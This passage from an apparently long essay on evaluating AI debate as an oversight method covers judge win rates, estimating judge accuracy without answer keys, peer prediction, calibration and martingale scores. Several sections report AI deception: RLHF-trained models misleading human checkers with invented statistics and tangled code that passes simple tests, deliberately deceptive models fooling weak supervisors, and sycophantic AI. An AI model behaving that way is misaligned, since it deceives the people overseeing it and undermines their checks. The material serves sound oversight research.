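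The protocol also treats the final human judgment as correct. That is reasonable if the last claim is about what a traffic count shows. But if it is about whether a child's asthma matters more than a shop's income, two people may sincerely give opposite answers, and the winner will depend on which of them the researchers ask.

### Other reasons for a lopsided win rate

The most obvious alternative explanation for an answer's repeated wins is that the judge already favoured it, so researchers should compare win rates with the judge's verdicts before the debate on every question. If an answer wins 80% of debates and the judge already chose it 80% of the time, the debates may have contributed nothing. The most informative questions are those where the judge originally rejected the winning answer.

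Another check is to use judges who already hold opposing views, rather than judges told to adopt them. Suppose closure wins 85% of debates with judges who originally favoured it and 60% with judges who opposed it. The 25-point gap shows that starting views still matter. But the second group's starting views cannot explain why most of them changed their minds, although a bias that both groups share still could.

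An answer may also win because it is popular or easy to state. A debater who wants to keep cars can give the vivid example of a closed shop, while the case for cleaner air may depend on a comparison of hospital records. Researchers can test the effect of being easy to state by varying the word limit. If keeping cars wins 70% of debates at 100 words a turn but only 50% at 1,000, much of its advantage probably came from being easier to explain. To test the effect of popularity, they can count how often a common but false belief wins debates on factual questions. TruthfulQA, one of the datasets Engels and colleagues used, consists of questions that people often get wrong because of such beliefs.

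Win rates can reward overconfidence too. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. One debater says 98%, and the other says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whichever figure turns out closer to the truth, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. They propose replacing wins with a score that heavily penalises near-certainty about something false. In a debate on values, researchers can apply such a score only to factual claims they can check later, but they can still look at whether one answer tends to win because its defenders sound more certain.

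Safety training could make a model worse at arguing one side, even though the case for that side is unchanged. A model trained to be honest and harmless may refuse to argue for some answers, or may add so many caveats that it loses. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* offers some indirect evidence. When the researchers picked the most persuasive of several attempts by a lone consultant, consultants defending wrong answers improved more than those defending right ones. The researchers suggest that the models' usual training had left them poor at defending wrong answers, so they had more room to improve.

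To check for this, researchers can count refusals and concessions on each side, and repeat the debates with a model with different safety training. They can also select the most persuasive of, say, 16 attempts at every speech on both sides. If closure's win rate then falls from 80% to 55%, the model was probably not making the best case for keeping cars. If the win rate stays high, reluctance is a less likely explanation but still a possible one, because a model that refuses every time will not produce a strong speech in 16 attempts.

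The debater's own leaning could have a similar effect, as it may have done in the 2025 experiment on moral dilemmas, and swapping sides doesn't remove it. To test for this, researchers can find one model that favours closure and another that favours keeping cars, and have each debate a copy of itself in front of the same judge. If closure wins 75% of the first model's debates and 70% of the second's, the models' leanings don't explain much of the result. If it wins 75% and 35%, they may explain most of it. Researchers can't run this test on questions where all the available models lean the same way, which may happen because they are trained on similar text.

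### Turning a win rate into a probability

If closure wins 80% of debates, that figure measures how often this model persuades this judge when arguing for closure, not the probability that closure is right. Researchers can convert the win rate into a probability only by calibrating it on questions with an answer key.

For example, researchers could run 50 debates on each of 1,000 questions with known answers. Suppose that on 200 of those questions, one answer won between 75% and 85% of the debates. If that answer was right on 180 of the 200, a win rate of about 80% would correspond to a 90% chance of being right. If it was right on only 120, the chance would be 60%. The conversion applies only to that judge, model and set of rules, so changing any of them would require a new calibration.

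It also assumes that the new questions resemble the old ones. If the test questions were about the effects of other local policies, that may be a reasonable assumption when the new question is whether a closure will reduce shops' takings. It is much harder to defend when the question is whether the cleaner air is worth the loss. Judges who recognise good evidence about shops might still be swayed by sympathetic stories when the question is about values. And if the question has no right answer, it makes no sense to give a probability that the winning answer is right.

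### What a 50–50 result can mean

An even split could mean that the two answers are equally well supported, that the judge can't follow the arguments and is guessing, or that the judge's leaning cancels out one answer's advantage, as when a is 1 and b is −1 in the log-odds model.

Researchers can narrow down the explanation by having several judges read each transcript more than once. If the same judge often gives different verdicts on the same transcript, the judge is guessing or finds the case very close. If judges agree on each transcript but different transcripts produce different winners, the result probably depends on which arguments the debaters happened to think of, and stronger debaters might settle the question. If half the judges always choose closure and the other half always choose cars, the overall 50% comes from two firm and opposite views. The judges may have different priorities,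 or half of them may be making the same mistake.

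## Can accuracy be estimated from judges' disagreements alone?

When two judges give opposite verdicts on a question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong, so disagreements carry some information about accuracy. Statisticians have long tried to extract it without an answer key. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) models errors in patient records by treating the true answer as a hidden variable and inferring each observer's error rates from all the observers' answers.

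The procedure starts from a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority verdict. It estimates how often each judge would be wrong if those answers were right, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the judges who seem to make fewer mistakes. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

### Three judges

The calculation is short with three judges. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and judge i is right with probability aᵢ whichever answer is correct. The judges must also be conditionally independent, which means that, given the true answer, knowing whether one judge erred doesn't change the probability that another did. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains the same condition for diagnostic tests. If someone already knows whether an animal is infected, learning one test's result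 doesn't change what they expect from the other.

The formula for a judge's agreement with a panel also applies to two judges:

agreementᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ).

Rearranging gives

(2aᵢ − 1)(2aⱼ − 1) = 2 × agreementᵢⱼ − 1.

Let xᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, where aᵢ is judge i's accuracy, so xᵢ is 0 for a judge who tosses a coin and 1 for a judge who is always right. Suppose judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, judges 1 and 3 on 66%, and judges 2 and 3 on 62%. Then x₁x₂ = 0.48, x₁x₃ = 0.32 and x₂x₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives x₁² = 0.64, so x₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Judges 2 and 3 are right 80% and 70% of the time.

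Two judges would not be enough. Agreement of 74% fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but also 100% and 74%, or 85% for both.

Even with three judges there is a second solution, in which x₁ is −0.8 and the judges are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They would agree with each other exactly as often as in the first solution. Researchers therefore have to assume that the judges beat chance, and they cannot confirm this from the verdicts, however many they collect. This is a strong assumption for debates, because one side may be skilfully defending a tempting wrong answer.

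The calculation also assumes that judges are equally accurate whichever answer is right. Researchers can make this true on average by choosing at random which answer to call A. If A has a fixed meaning, such as "true", the calculation needs two error rates for each judge. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* counts seven unknowns for three tests in one population: two error rates per test and the share of subjects with the disease. Three tests can produce eight patterns of results, which supply seven independent counts. These are just enough to solve for the unknowns, with none left to check whether the assumptions hold.

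The estimates are also imprecise. With 100 questions, the margin of error on the first judge's 90% would be roughly 15 percentage points, compared with six if researchers had an answer key. Without one, they would need about 1,000 questions to reduce the margin to five points.

### Two judges and two sets of questions

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate the tests' error rates if researchers use both on two populations with different rates of the disease. Each test must have the same error rates in both populations, which leaves six unknowns and six independent counts.

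Hui and Walter's example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. To check this, Hui and Walter relied on something like an answer key for some of the patients, 362 people whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed. The tests had missed 3.0% and 3.3% of them, close to the model's estimates. That match is reassuring because conditional independence was doubtful here. Hui and Walter consider it reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but these were both skin tests.

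In a debate experiment, the two populations could be a set of claims from reference books and a set from rumours. Each judge's error rates would have to be the same on both sets, which is unlikely if rumours are more misleading. Researchers also couldn't randomise the labels, because A would then be right half the time in both sets, and the method only works if that proportion differs between them.

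### When judges read the same transcript

Conditional independence is the assumption most likely to fail in a debate. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, allows for dependence between two of its tests because both measure the same biological process. Judges who read the same transcript may also make dependent errors, since the same false statistic or confident tone can mislead all of them. AI judges also tend to share errors regardless of the transcript.

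Suppose the three judges respond only to persuasiveness, picking the more persuasive side 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent lapses. Pairs of judges will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, as before, and the method will again return 90%, 80% and 70%. But those figures measure how often each judge picks the more persuasive side. The judges' accuracy also depends on how often that side is right.

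| How often the more persuasive side is right | Judge 1's accuracy | Judge 2's accuracy | Judge 3's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 38% | 42% |

All four rows produce the same agreements. In the last one, the judge whom the method rates highest is the least accurate.

Judges can also violate the assumption even when no one misleads them. Suppose half the questions are so easy that every judge gets them right, and every judge guesses on the rest. Each judge is then right 75% of the time, and any two agree on 75% of questions. The formula gives (2a − 1)² = 0.5, or an accuracy of about 85%, which is too high because the judges' errors all fall on the hard questions.

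One remedy is to have each judge read a different debate on the same question. If the more persuasive side is right 60% of the time, independently in each debate, any two of the three judges would agree on only about 51% of questions, and the formula would correctly estimate the judges' accuracies as 58%, 56% and 54%. But researchers would need tens of thousands of questions to distinguish that level of agreement from chance. And if one answer is easier to defend whoever is debating, separate debates will still share that bias.

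Researchers can look for signs of the problem in the verdicts. Sometimes the formula returns an impossible result, such as an accuracy of 102%, which suggests that something is wrong. With four or more judges, researchers can also compare the agreements the model predicts with the real ones. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tested such checks on about 500,000 simulated data sets. Each had results from four diagnostic tests, and the first two tests shared errors when a patient had the disease.

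A model that wrongly assumed independence tended to overestimate how many cases those two tests caught, typically by about nine percentage points and sometimes by far more. The checks detected a problem in 65% to 74% of data sets, but they identified the correct pair only 10% to 12% of the time. They flagged the other pair, whose errors were independent, 50% to 65% of the time. A researcher who used the checks to decide which judges to distrust would often pick the wrong ones. The checks would find nothing in the persuasiveness example, because the judges' verdicts fit the model perfectly.

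### Paying judges for honest verdicts

So far this section has assumed that judges report what they think. But a paid judge may not read the debate, and an AI judge in training will learn whatever earns a reward. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to make honest reports pay best when nobody can check the answers. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to a 2005 paper by Miller and colleagues and compare several later versions.

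The simplest rule, output agreement, pays judges each time their answer matches another judge's. This encourages judges to over-report the popular answer. A judge who opposes closing the city centre to cars, but expects 70% of the others to vote for closure, will earn more on average by voting for it too. If every judge always answered "A" without reading anything, they would all earn the maximum.

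Another rule, correlated agreement, takes how often two judges' answers match on the same question and subtracts how often their answers match on different questions. Judges who are right 90% and 80% of the time match on 74% of questions. If A and B are equally common, their answers to different questions match 50% of the time, so they score 0.24. Judges who always answer "A" match 100% of the time in both cases and score zero.

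Always answering "A" is still an equilibrium under this rule, because a judge who reads carefully while everyone else does this also scores zero and so gains nothing by switching. Judges who all report the opposite of what they think score 0.24, the same as honest judges, which is another case of the mirror-image problem. Judges who always name the side with the longer argument score 0.50, about twice the honest score, because they agree on every question while their answers to different questions match only half the time. The rule can discourage judges from misreporting their opinions, but not from basing those opinions on something easier to agree about.

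### Surprisingly popular answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, needs only one question. Each judge gives a verdict and predicts how many others will give each answer. Judges earn more for giving answers that are more common than the judges predicted, and for making accurate predictions. The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec and colleagues developed later, uses the same information to select whichever answer is more common than predicted.

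Suppose judges are asked whether closing the city centre to cars would reduce shops' takings. Of these judges, 60% say yes and 40% say no, but on average they predicted that 75% would say yes and 25% no. "No" is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it against the majority. The truth serum's bonus for an answer is the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, which is ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for "no" and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for "yes". (The full method averages the predictions in a slightly different way.)

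The minority could be right because some judges know of a similar city where takings rose. These judges answer "no" but expect most people not to have heard of that city. The other judges have no reason to expect many people to answer "no". The gap between votes and predictions then reveals knowledge that can't be seen from the votes alone.

This might help with debates, because a judge who spots a trick may predict that others will fall for it. But an answer can also be more popular than predicted because people misjudge each other. If drivers who want to keep their cars rarely admit it, keeping cars will be surprisingly popular whether or not the case for it is good. On a question of value, the rule may only find the opinion whose popularity people most underestimate. As with the other payment rules, honesty is only one of the possible equilibria under the truth serum.

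### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tried peer prediction on AI models. Several models, called participants, write answers to a question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer (the target) with and without seeing another participant's answer (the source). The source's score is

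ln P(target answer | source answer) − ln P(target answer).

If the source's answer doubles the probability the expert gives to the target's answer, the source earns ln 2, or about 0.69. The participants take turns in each role. The idea is that a model that understands a question well can help the expert predict even other models' mistakes, while a model that understands less can't help the expert predict the stronger model's answers.

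Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, provided the participants and the expert share the same prior expectations about one another's answers. Some dishonest equilibria can give an equal reward. For example, if every model swapped yes and no and the expert accounted for the swap, their answers would predict one another equally well. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different expectations, which requires a large and representative pool of participants and experts.

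To test the method in training, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure accuracy. The expert had 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of Llama's eight billion.

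This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on ratings from a seven-billion-parameter AI judge. That is a strong result for such a weak supervisor, but only one of the four participants in this experiment was instructed to deceive, so honest answers could match the majority.

The results for evaluation are more mixed. The researchers measured how closely answers' scores correlated with their correctness, using experts of different sizes, and did the same for an ordinary AI judge that rated answers directly.

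| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Comparing a continuous score with a simple right or wrong can't fully explain these low correlations, though Qiu and colleagues give it as the reason. If scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.8. The comparison also can't explain why the largest expert gave higher scores to wrong answers.

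When the researchers averaged scores and accuracy within each field, the correlation rose to 0.50. It was 0.80 for mathematics, but 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. They suggest that the method resists deception better in scientific fields because models' prior expectations are more similar there. If so, the method will probably do badly on questions of value, where people start from very different views.

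### When the supervisor is much weaker

Surprisingly, peer prediction scores became better at distinguishing honest participants from deceptive ones as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. AI judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can't answer a question alone has to rely on the participant, so a misleading participant does more damage to the expert's predictions and gets a lower score.

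The pattern is less regular in individual comparisons. In one, the participants were an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. An expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions, compared with 77% for an expert with 1.5 billion parameters, 44% for one with 3 billion and 74% for one with 7 billion. A developer therefore couldn't choose an expert by size alone and would need to test it on questions with known answers, as the researchers recommend.

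Deceptive majorities are a more serious problem. With four participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still scored higher when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. One misleading transcript could easily lead most judges on a panel to the wrong answer.

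In this study, the scores depended mostly on the judges' written reasons, because these made up most of the text. Judges who repeat a debater's phrases make one another's reasons easier to predict, so they might score well without judging the debate well.

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes a method that needs no other judges. The method runs one AI system several times on the same task and compares the outputs with its outputs on other tasks. The score measures how much the output reveals about the task, not whether it is correct. An AI judge that always picked the longer argument would score very well, since its verdict would stay the same on every rerun of a debate but vary between debates.

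### Agreement about facts and agreement about taste

*The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026) uses disagreements between AI judges to estimate their competence in a contest that the models both set and mark. Twelve models each wrote template paragraphs that had to be true of several unrelated subjects once the key words were changed. One template described both a bacterium following a chemical trail and a climber finding a route up a mountain. The models then rated one another's work from 1 to 10 for factual accuracy and for other qualities such as beauty.

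Nordfors subtracts each judge's average rating, so that lenient and strict judges are comparable, and then finds the single pattern of high and low ratings that best accounts for what remains. If rᵢⱼ is judge i's adjusted rating of paragraph j, this means finding numbers uᵢ and vⱼ such that rᵢⱼ is roughly proportional to uᵢvⱼ. A judge with a high u follows the shared pattern closely and counts as competent. Like the three-judge calculation, this method works only if truth is the only thing competent judges have in common.

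The models' total scores, which combined their writing and judging on all criteria, had a correlation of 0.98 with their accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with an answer key. The models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and many tests would rank such unequal models in a similar order, so the high correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The estimates of factual judging were less stable than the totals. On a scale that set a reference model at 7, one judge's competence was estimated at 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01 in three runs of the contest.

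The method also penalises judges who are right when the others are wrong. Nordfors simulated a judge who exactly reproduced the group's consensus, and this judge received a competence rating of 5.15. Reversing the judge's view of a fifth of the paragraphs lowered the rating to 3.79, and would have done so even if every reversal had corrected a mistake. In a debate, the only judge to notice a false claim would be rated lower for noticing it.

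Nordfors rejects this method for beauty and the other subjective criteria. He argues that agreement on matters of taste is shared convention, so giving more weight to judges who agree would favor those closest to the average. He measures consistency instead. Judges rate each entry alongside a reference entry whose score he sets, and he varies that score from 5 to 6, 7 and 8 to see whether their ratings of the other entries keep the same pattern. He acknowledges that a judge who consistently applies a private misconception can pass this test, which is also true of a delayed retest.

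### What is the hidden variable if there is no correct answer?

The calculation produces an accuracy for each judge whether or not the questions have correct answers. Suppose there are 1,000 local decisions in which one option is better for clean air and the other is better for trade. Residents choose the option with cleaner air 90% of the time and shopkeepers choose it 30% of the time, with each person's lapses independent of everyone else's. Two residents will agree on 82% of the decisions, two shopkeepers on 58%, and a resident and a shopkeeper on 34%.

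Suppose researchers apply the three-judge formula to two residents and one shopkeeper, and assume that most of the judges beat chance. The estimated accuracy is 90% for the residents and 30% for the shopkeeper. With two shopkeepers and one resident, the estimate is 70% for the shopkeepers and only 10% for the resident, even though none of her verdicts has changed. Her estimate drops because the hidden variable is whichever priority most of the panel shares.

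A moral realist could reply that the hidden variable might still be the moral truth, and it would be if truth were the only reason judges' verdicts tended to match. But people who grew up in the same culture, and AI models trained on similar text, can agree for many other reasons, and a researcher can't tell from the verdicts alone why they match.

Researchers can at least check whether the judges share one standard or use different ones. Nordfors lets a new judge replace an old one only if the main pattern in the factual ratings is at least twice as strong as the next. In the contest's third run, the ratio was only 1.29. In a debate on values, two patterns of similar strength might come from two groups of judges with different priorities. A single dominant pattern would be harder to interpret, since it could reflect good judgment, a common upbringing or one debater's greater persuasiveness.

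The estimates make more sense for conditional questions, such as which holiday suits a traveller's stated priorities, because judges can be more or less accurate about those. The judges' errors would still have to be independent, which is easier to arrange if they research the destinations separately than if they all read the same debate.

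## What do judges' confidence and satisfaction show?

A verdict doesn't record how sure the judge was. A judge who barely favours closing the city centre to cars gives the same verdict as one with no doubts, so researchers often ask judges for ratings as well. These ratings can measure quite different things.

| Rating | Question for the judge | How researchers can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | How likely is it that your verdict is right? | Compare it with an answer key |
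| Feeling of understanding | How well do you understand the issue? | Ask the judge to explain it |
| Satisfaction | How happy are you with debate as a way of deciding this? | No outside check, since it reports the judge's own attitude |
| Perceived fairness | Did each side get a fair hearing? | Compare it with the results of side and order swaps |

A shopkeeper might be certain that closure is a mistake, follow every argument, and think both sides got a fair hearing, but still be unhappy that a debate between two AI systems settled the matter.

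### Calibration and the Brier score

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy. For example, a judge who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments should be right about 70% of the time (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026).

The Brier score measures how far a judge's confidence was from what turned out to be true. If cᵢ is the confidence in verdict i, and yᵢ is 1 if that verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, the score is the average of (cᵢ − yᵢ)², and lower is better. If a judge gives four verdicts with 90% confidence and three are right, the score is (3 × 0.01 + 0.81)/4, or 0.21. Confidence of 75% each time would have given 0.19, and 50% would have given 0.25.

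A low score requires knowledge as well as calibration. Someone who says 50% every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated but still scores 0.25.

Neither measure can be calculated without an answer key. The judge who was 90% confident in four verdicts would score 0.01 if all four were right and 0.81 if all four were wrong, and the ratings don't show which score is closer to the true one.

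Disagreement among judges can still reveal overconfidence. If judges split 60–40 on a question with one right answer, at most 60% of them can be right, so an average confidence of 90% is at least 30 points too high. This check can't detect overconfidence when all the judges agree.

It isn't clear what 90% confidence would mean on a question of value that has no right answer. To measure how well judges know their own views, researchers could instead ask them how likely they are to give the same verdict in a month, then retest them and score those predictions.

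### Contested claims about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows what confidence ratings can reveal when there is an answer key. The researchers used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people whose beliefs about the pandemic matched the scientific consensus and 34 who were skeptical of it. (They also tested AI judges on claims about climate change.)

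Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, and then gave both again. Judges could ask questions in either format. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges and protocol | Correct before | Correct after | Changed verdict | Shift in confidence towards the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 24.1% | +15.3 |
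| Mainstream, consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 38.3% | −12.6 |
| Skeptical, debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 28.2% | +14.6 |
| Skeptical, consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 34.8% | +6.9 |

In the last column, confidence in a right verdict is positive and confidence in a wrong one is negative. Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy (p < 0.01).

Most of that gap came from the mainstream judges, who went from a right verdict to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. For skeptical judges, the final difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.2). A statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims did not clearly show that debate helps mainstream judges more than skeptical ones (p = 0.13). The two groups also started out about equally accurate, so the skeptics' general views had not made them much less accurate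 on these claims.

A lone consultant could be very persuasive. When judges started out right and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, about half switched to it. When judges started out wrong and the consultant argued for the truth, about three quarters switched.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both formats, especially above 80%, where judges were the most overconfident. Consultancy made this worse. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after became 20.0 points more confident with a consultant and 9.9 points more confident with a debate (p < 0.05). A researcher with only the ratings would have seen that these judges became more confident, but not that they were still wrong. In the later experiment by Carro and colleagues, however, highly confident verdicts after a debate were more reliable.

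The Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. The gap is partly due to the debate judges being right more often. A judge with their accuracy of 70.1% who always reported that figure as their confidence would score 0.21. Doing the same with the consultancy judges' accuracy of 60.0% would score 0.24. The debate judges came close to 0.21, but the consultancy judges did much worse than 0.24 and would have scored better by reporting 50% every time.

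### When approval rises and accuracy doesn't

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to check each answer or ten minutes to check each program.

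After the models were trained, people approved of their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. On questions about passages, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The people checking the programs spent slightly longer on each one and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. The models had become better at hiding mistakes. They invented statistics, defended wrong answers more consistently, and wrote tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tended to try.

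People also became more confident in their mistakes, giving 100% confidence ratings to more of their wrong answers about the passages. But Wen and colleagues warn that these ratings are not true probabilities, because of how the study paid people. Someone checking a program earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $1 for an incorrect one, compared with $4 and $2 at 75%. A person who thought their verdict was 60% likely to be right would expect to earn $5.80 by claiming 100% confidence and $3.20 by claiming 75%.

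A payment based on the Brier score would remove this incentive. The same person would expect a penalty of 0.24 for honestly reporting 60% and 0.40 for claiming 100%. But researchers need an answer key to calculate the penalty, so they can't pay judges this way on questions without one.

The models in this study had no opponent, so the results apply more directly to consultancy than to debate. An opposing debater might have pointed out the invented statistics.

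### Feeling that you understand

People often overestimate how well they understand things. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil found that people thought they knew how objects such as bicycles and zips worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In a later study by Chromik and colleagues, people who read explanations of an AI system's behaviour felt they understood it but were poor at predicting what it would do in new cases.

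A debate could easily make judges think they understand an issue better than they do, because two fluent speakers have organised it into a few clear points. Researchers can test for this by having judges rate their understanding, explain the losing side's best argument without looking at the transcript, and then rate their understanding again. A sharp drop in the rating would suggest that the first one mostly reflected how easy the debate was to read.

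The evidence that AI assistance makes people overconfident is mixed. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI help raised people's scores by about three points, but people overestimated their scores by about four. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a study of 704 people, both those who had used AI and those who had not underestimated their scores on a six-question test. The differences between conditions could be due to chance (p = 0.219).

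It may matter more whether the AI shows people evidence against their view. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Those who received random examples that fitted the rule discovered it almost five times as often as those who used an ordinary GPT model. According to the paper, this is because an AI that supplies examples to fit a person's guess can make the person very sure of that guess on little evidence.

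*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for two-sided formats. Among people who were somewhat familiar with a problem but unsure they could solve it, those who read points for and against the AI's answer performed best and were least likely to trust a wrong answer. This fits the COVID-19 results, though a single AI wrote both sets of points, without competing against an opponent.

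### The martingale test

Even without an answer key, changes in judges' confidence can reveal some errors in how they weigh evidence. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that closing the city centre would reduce shops' takings. A debate might move her to 80% or to 40%, but she should not be able to predict which. If she expected to end up at 80%, she would already have reason to be 80% sure. If she weighs evidence correctly, her confidence after the debate should, on average, equal her confidence before it. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

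He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a measurement. If b is a belief before reasoning, expressed as a probability, and Δb is the change afterwards, they fit the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The score is β₁, which should be zero. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts 20 points higher than another will on average gain two points more.

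The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, decisions about whether to accept scientific papers, and opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, and GPT-4o rated the belief they expressed at each stage. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasts and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions.

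Debate gave less consistent results. None of the 18 scores for forecasts was clearly different from zero, and 12 were negative. On the Reddit opinions, 17 of 18 were positive, but only four were statistically significant. So debate may have prevented entrenchment on factual questions but not on questions of value, though the scores seem too imprecise to be sure.

The outcomes of the forecast events later became known, so He and colleagues could compare the scores with accuracy. Scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. For step-by-step forecasts, a score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score above 0.25. They did not find a convincing link for the decisions about scientific papers, which they attribute to the randomness of acceptance decisions. Nobody can make this comparison for opinions about values.

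### Why a good judge can fail the test

The test assumes that the judge's starting beliefs are well calibrated. A misinformed judge should move in a predictable direction. For example, researchers could reasonably expect a good debate to move a judge who believes a popular myth away from it, and that would be a success.

Suppose a judge is 90% sure of answer A on half the questions and 10% sure on the rest, but A is right on 60% of the first half and 40% of the second. An ideal debate would move every belief in A to 100% or 0%, whichever is correct. The judge's average belief in A would fall from 90% to 60% on the first half and rise from 10% to 40% on the second. The score would be −0.75, far from zero, even though every final verdict would be right.

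Underconfidence produces the opposite result. Suppose the judge starts at 60% on questions where A is right 90% of the time, and at 40% on questions where A is right 10% of the time. The same ideal debate then gives a score of +3, which would look like extreme entrenchment. A score far from zero therefore shows that something was wrong with either the judge's starting beliefs or the way the judge revised them, but it doesn't show which. To find out, researchers would need to check the judge's starting beliefs on similar questions with known answers.

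Passing the test doesn't prove much either, because a judge who never changes their mind passes with a score of zero. The score also doesn't detect a shift that is the same for everyone. If a debate moved every belief 15 points towards A, β₀ would be 0.15 but β₁ would still be zero, so researchers should report both.

Another difficulty is that human judges' ratings vary from moment to moment. If 10% of the variation in their starting ratings is noise and the debate changes nobody's mind, ratings that happened to be too high will tend to fall and those that were too low will tend to rise, so the score will be about −0.1. That is enough to hide entrenchment as strong as the average for the Reddit opinions. Asking judges for their starting belief twice, in different words, would show how noisy the ratings are.

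### Satisfaction and perceived fairness

Satisfaction and perceived fairness measure whether people find a process acceptable, but they can't substitute for a measure of accuracy. Acceptability can matter in its own right on a question of value. If residents and shopkeepers weigh clean air and trade differently, they may not reach the same verdict even after reflection, yet they still have to live with one decision. A process that the losing side accepts has an advantage over one that it rejects, even if both lead to the same verdict.

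Researchers should report ratings from the losing side separately, since people tend to like a process that gives them what they want. Suppose a debate closes the centre, and 80% of residents who favoured closure are satisfied with the debate, but only 35% of the shopkeepers who opposed it are. The 35% is more useful, but it needs a comparison. If only 15% of the shopkeepers would be satisfied with a council committee that made the same decision, the debate has made the loss easier to accept. Collecting fairness ratings before announcing the verdict would also help keep the result from influencing them.

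Who gives the ratings also matters. Paid judges recruited online may enjoy a debate about a city they have never visited, but their satisfaction is weak evidence of whether local shopkeepers would accept the outcome.

A process can also seem fair without being fair. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts towards the side that used them, and a judge who didn't notice the tricks could have rated the debate fair. Conversely, shopkeepers may feel that a debate was rigged because it was mostly about air pollution, even if swapping the sides and the speaking order leaves the verdict unchanged. Asking people whether anyone raised the consideration that mattered most to them, and whether the other side answered it, would help to explain a low rating.

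## How can these metrics be tested on questions with known answers?

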